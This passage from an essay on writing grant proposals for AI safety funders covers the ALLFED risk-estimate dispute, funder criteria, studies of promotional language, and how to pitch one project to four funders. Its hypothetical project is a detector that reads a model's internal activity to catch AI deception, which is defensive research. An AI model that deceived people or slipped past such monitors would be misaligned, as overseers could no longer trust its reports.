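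The comparison is too informal to show that Zvi's list taught applicants to perform. The fund had added its speculation-grant filter since 2021, and tidy, well-connected applicants probably get through it more easily. More than twice as many organisations applied, and almost all of them wanted to expand, which would have raised their requests even if none had read the list. Zvi had also based the list on what worked in 2021, so some applicants must have fitted it before he wrote it. He may also have noticed the pattern more once he had described it. A better test would compare the applications of every organisation that applied in both years, but only the fund could do that.

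The evidence about the evaluator is stronger because Zvi was describing changes he made himself. Anyone who followed his 2021 advice in 2024 had at least one recommender who marked it down. Evaluators can also read published reasons, so an applicant who copies last year's successful framing may be copying one that evaluators have learned to distrust.

In 2024, Zvi was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake. Either someone he trusted was working on the project or vouching for it, or the applicant had done something impressive that he could verify. He admitted that this favours insiders and didn't know how to prevent it with so little time. An outsider can at least put a verifiable achievement in the first paragraph, where a hurried reader will see it.

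### A disputed number and a candid account of failure

Zvi's warning about lying also covered claims that an applicant sincerely believed. In the 2021 round, he and the other recommenders considered the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for cheap ways to feed people after a nuclear war or similar catastrophe. ALLFED's estimate of its own impact depended on the yearly probability of nuclear war. Critics objected that it had averaged a range of probabilities and used that average for every future year.

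Compounding an average annual risk overstates the long-run risk when the true annual figure is uncertain. Suppose, for example, that the annual risk of war is either 10 per cent or 1 per cent, with equal probability. The average is 5.5 per cent, which implies a 68 per cent chance of war within 20 years. But the chance is 88 per cent if the higher figure is right and 18 per cent if the lower one is, which average to only 53 per cent. Compounding the average ignores the fact that each peaceful year is evidence for the lower figure. After 20 peaceful years, the higher figure would have only a 13 per cent chance of being right, and the average annual risk would have fallen to about 2 per cent.

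The critics minded the error less than ALLFED's failure to correct it when somebody pointed it out. Zvi made his own estimate, found that ALLFED deserved funding anyway, and applied only a moderate penalty. ALLFED received a grant, but he thought the doubts about its honesty had probably made the grant smaller.

ALLFED replied publicly that its method was sound and that well-informed people disagreed about it. Its figure came from a study that broke an accidental war between the United States and Russia into steps, such as a false alarm reaching a higher level of command. The study had already accounted for some of those steps never having happened, so lowering the result again because there had been no war would count the same evidence twice. ALLFED added that the figure left out deliberate wars and wars involving China, so the total risk could well be higher.

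This was a good answer about past years, but another reader pointed out that the objection concerned future ones. Dave Denkenberger of ALLFED then spent several hours on the phone with Zvi, and ALLFED lowered its estimate both for the years since the study's data ended and for the years ahead. Zvi was satisfied and had no remaining worries about good faith. Even with the lower estimate, ALLFED calculated that its work compared well with AI safety.

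The critics therefore seem to have been right about the calculation, but ALLFED was right that its case didn't depend on it. Zvi thought funders shared the blame because they ask for numbers and reward high ones. He also suspected that if ALLFED had corrected the figure earlier, someone would have treated that as a confession.

SaferAI, the French risk-management group that Adam Gleave funded through Manifund, took the opposite approach and described its own weaknesses. Richardson called its account of how the project might fail especially helpful, and remarked that such accounts can easily miss the real problem. The management weaknesses that SaferAI admitted also worried Gleave, but he wrote on Manifund that in principle he would be excited to fund at least the next $300,000 of its plans, although he had only about $125,000 left.

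SaferAI's candour also gave Richardson a reason to doubt the grant. Still, anyone who looked at the staff list could have found the same weakness, so SaferAI revealed little by mentioning it and showed that it understood its own problems. Applicants risk more when they disclose a weakness that only they know about, and neither of these cases shows how evaluators treat such disclosures.

### What funders now ask applicants for

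Coefficient Giving made this kind of candour one of the criteria in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Staff considered whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail or do harm. Applicants were meant to pick out the serious risks rather than list every possible one, because choosing shows that they can set priorities. Staff also considered the plan for reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's record and judgement, and whether the budget was reasonable. Applicants started with a short form meant to take no more than an hour, which staff assessed mainly on plan, record and judgement.

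For research projects, Coefficient Giving suggested asking whether any of the most likely results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A promise to inform policymakers doesn't answer that question. If a study could find that AI audits catch most dangerous models or that they miss most of them, the applicant should be able to name a rule that would make sense after only one of those findings. Few of the published policy reasons for grants are that specific.

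The table compares Zvi's 2021 advice with what three funders have since published.

| | Zvi's 2021 list | Coefficient Giving, governance call | Transformative AI Fund | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Ask for a lot | First grants usually $200,000 to $2 million a year | Usually under $150,000 | Early grants of $5,000 to $50,000 encouraged |
| Subject | Fit a recognised cause | Six preferred areas | Broad, and open to unexpected ideas | No official restriction by cause |
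| Risk | Avoid obvious harms | Name the most important risks | Most grants expected to achieve little | Proposals can include an account of likely failure |

The amount an applicant needs now largely determines which funder to approach. Coefficient Giving wanted projects under $200,000 a year to try elsewhere first, while the Transformative AI Fund was set up for projects of that size. Coefficient Giving also discouraged proposals to start new organisations with broad aims, whereas EA Funds especially wants to help people start something new. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for, so fitting a familiar story should matter less there.

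Choosing the right programme also matters within Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical safety, issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas and starred its favourites. It said staff might ask applicants to connect their research to two scenarios, one with AI agents of nearly human ability and one with systems far more capable than humans. Training and events belong in a separate programme, described in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. A researcher whose technical proposal includes a paragraph on training newcomers is therefore making a field-building case to people whose job is to judge the research.

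Manifund's applicants write for a wider audience, since Manifund makes their proposals public. Sometimes a regrantor makes the case for a grant before the applicant has asked for one. In 2023 Joel Becker learned that Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had inexpensive ideas for experiments at AI companies. Long wasn't sure whether to ask the companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker thought this was absurd and paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, and Manifund ranks the grant among its best.

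### What studies of grant proposals have found

Statistical research on proposal wording comes from mainstream science, where some researchers have been able to read rejected applications as well as successful ones. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from one American university to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. Their dictionary had 139 terms that a writer could usually replace with more neutral ones without changing the information.

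The estimated chance of funding from Novo Nordisk rose from 11 per cent for the proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21 per cent for those with the most, after adjusting for applicants' publications, earlier grants, age, gender and other factors. The American applications showed a similar pattern.

*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied 11,535 medical applications to Novo Nordisk and the NIH. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 47 per cent higher odds of funding at Novo Nordisk and 51 per cent higher odds at the NIH. This study shares authors and funders with the other one, so the two are not independent evidence.

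Those figures are less useful to an applicant than they seem. The average Novo Nordisk proposal had 2,805 words, so an extra percentage point means adding 28 promotional words, roughly doubling the usual number. Promotional words averaged 1.02 per cent of funded proposals and 0.98 per cent of unfunded ones, a difference of about one word per proposal. Even if the words themselves caused the higher success rate, adding five would raise an average applicant's chance only from 17.4 to about 18.4 per cent.

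Promotional language may not itself win funding, since people with better ideas may simply describe them more enthusiastically. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional language also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, and that the funded ones led to papers in more prominent journals. But the same study found no link between the novelty of a Novo Nordisk proposal and its chance of funding, so novelty alone can't easily explain why proposals with more promotional language were funded more often. Reviewers may have noticed other strengths that a count of references misses.

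Language models have made enthusiastic, fluent prose very easy to produce. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports on Dashun Wang and colleagues' study of American federal grant proposals. Language model use rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and proposals soon split into two groups, one of which showed little sign of AI help. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, proposals that relied more on AI were more likely to win NIH money and to lead to published papers, but few of those papers became highly influential. The researchers worry that funders will support more generic ideas. These findings are correlations, and scientists who adopt new tools quickly may be more productive anyway.

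These results may not carry over to AI safety funders. An NIH panel reads thousands of words from each applicant, while a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund may have nine minutes for an application and a friend who knows the applicant. Peng and colleagues found that length and readability had little or no relation to success, but that seems unlikely to hold when the reader has nine minutes. So a safety researcher has a good reason to write clearly but much less reason to add adjectives. Evaluators are also adapting to the volume of text. Zvi, for example, was already using the AI system Claude to help with his reading in 2024.

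### One project in four applications

An applicant can change the emphasis for each funder without changing the facts. Suppose the hypothetical student with the lie detector now works with an engineer, and they want $80,000 for eight months of work. The following is true of their project.

- The detector reads a model's internal activity, so this is interpretability research. In a small model it sorted true statements from lies correctly 85 per cent of the time on familiar topics but only 60 per cent on new ones, where guessing gives 50.
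- They will test it on three larger models and compare it with a simpler method, in which a second AI system reads the conversation and looks for lies.
- The first $25,000 pays for one model. If the detector gets less than 70 per cent on new topics, they will publish the result and stop. They put their chance of passing at one in three.
- An undergraduate will help for the summer, at a cost of $4,000.
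- A government official heard them give a talk and asked for a copy of the results.

All four applications would contain these facts, the same budget, and the names of the other funders. Only the opening and the order of the contents would differ.

An applicant to Coefficient Giving might write, "Developers could monitor an AI agent's internal activity for signs of deception, but only if the monitor catches lies it wasn't trained on. Ours barely does, so we will test whether it works better in larger models and whether it beats reading the conversation." The 2025 technical call asked for research on monitors of this kind. It also noted that interpretability had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals, so the comparison with reading the conversation belongs near the top of the application. That call has closed, but MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists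 processing incoming proposals and drafting part of a future call among the tasks for MATS trainees on the team.

An applicant to the Transformative AI Fund might write, "We have a working pilot and no funding. With $25,000 we can find out in three months whether this is worth pursuing. It probably won't work, but if it does, developers will have a new way to catch deceptive models." A fund that tolerates failure should care more about the cheap first stage than about a long track record.

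*The Survival and Flourishing Fund.* "Anyone can run our pilot in ten minutes. A researcher outside our group has repeated it and will answer questions. The first $25,000 is much the most valuable, because we may not need the rest." The charity that hosts the project would apply. This opening tells a recommender how to draw her curve, and it starts with something she can check. (The applicants would need to have such a researcher, of course, and to name them.)

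An application to Manifund could open with "Our detector will probably fail on new topics, and here is why we think it is still worth testing." The applicants would explain the pilot in enough detail for a regrantor who works on interpretability to argue with it in public. Small grants have worked well in this area. Manifund counts among its successes a $25,000 grant that paid for six months of Joseph Bloom's research, during which he released a widely used set of interpretability tools.

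The undergraduate and the official appear in all four applications, in one sentence each. An applicant could easily inflate these mentions into a claim that the project trains the next generation of safety researchers and informs government policy. A funder would find the exaggeration hard to catch because both parts of the claim have some basis in fact.

### A test for inflated claims

The applicants can test such a claim by asking what they would change about the project or the request if it were false. If the official never opened the results, the applicants would still run the same experiments for the same $80,000, so policy influence isn't a reason for the project. They can mention that an official asked for the results, but they shouldn't build a policy case on it. If the undergraduate had no interest in a safety career, the applicants might do the summer's work themselves and ask for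 $76,000, so the field-building claim supports $4,000 of the request.

The applicants could discuss policy at length if a regulator had asked them for a written procedure for testing commercial models and they had budgeted $15,000 to produce it. Policy would then be a real part of the plan, because they would drop the procedure and ask for less money if the regulator lost interest.

The same question applies to direct technical claims. Would the student carry on if she learned that no developer could ever use her detector, but that it would still make a good paper? She might have good scientific reasons to, but then she shouldn't tell a safety funder that the project exists to make AI safer.

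A claim can fail this test and still be true. The official might read the results and act on them, even though the applicants would have done the work anyway, and a funder may reasonably give that chance some weight. Failing the test shows only that the benefit didn't shape the plan. A cynical applicant could also pass it by adding an unnecessary policy workshop just to have something to drop.

Evaluators can help check whether a claimed benefit shaped an applicant's plan by asking for a second budget that leaves out the benefit. If the two budgets are identical, the benefit adds no cost and probably had little influence on the plan. ALLFED could have applied the same test to its estimate of the risk of nuclear war. A lower figure changed neither its plans nor Zvi's view that it deserved the money, so it could have given that figure from the start.
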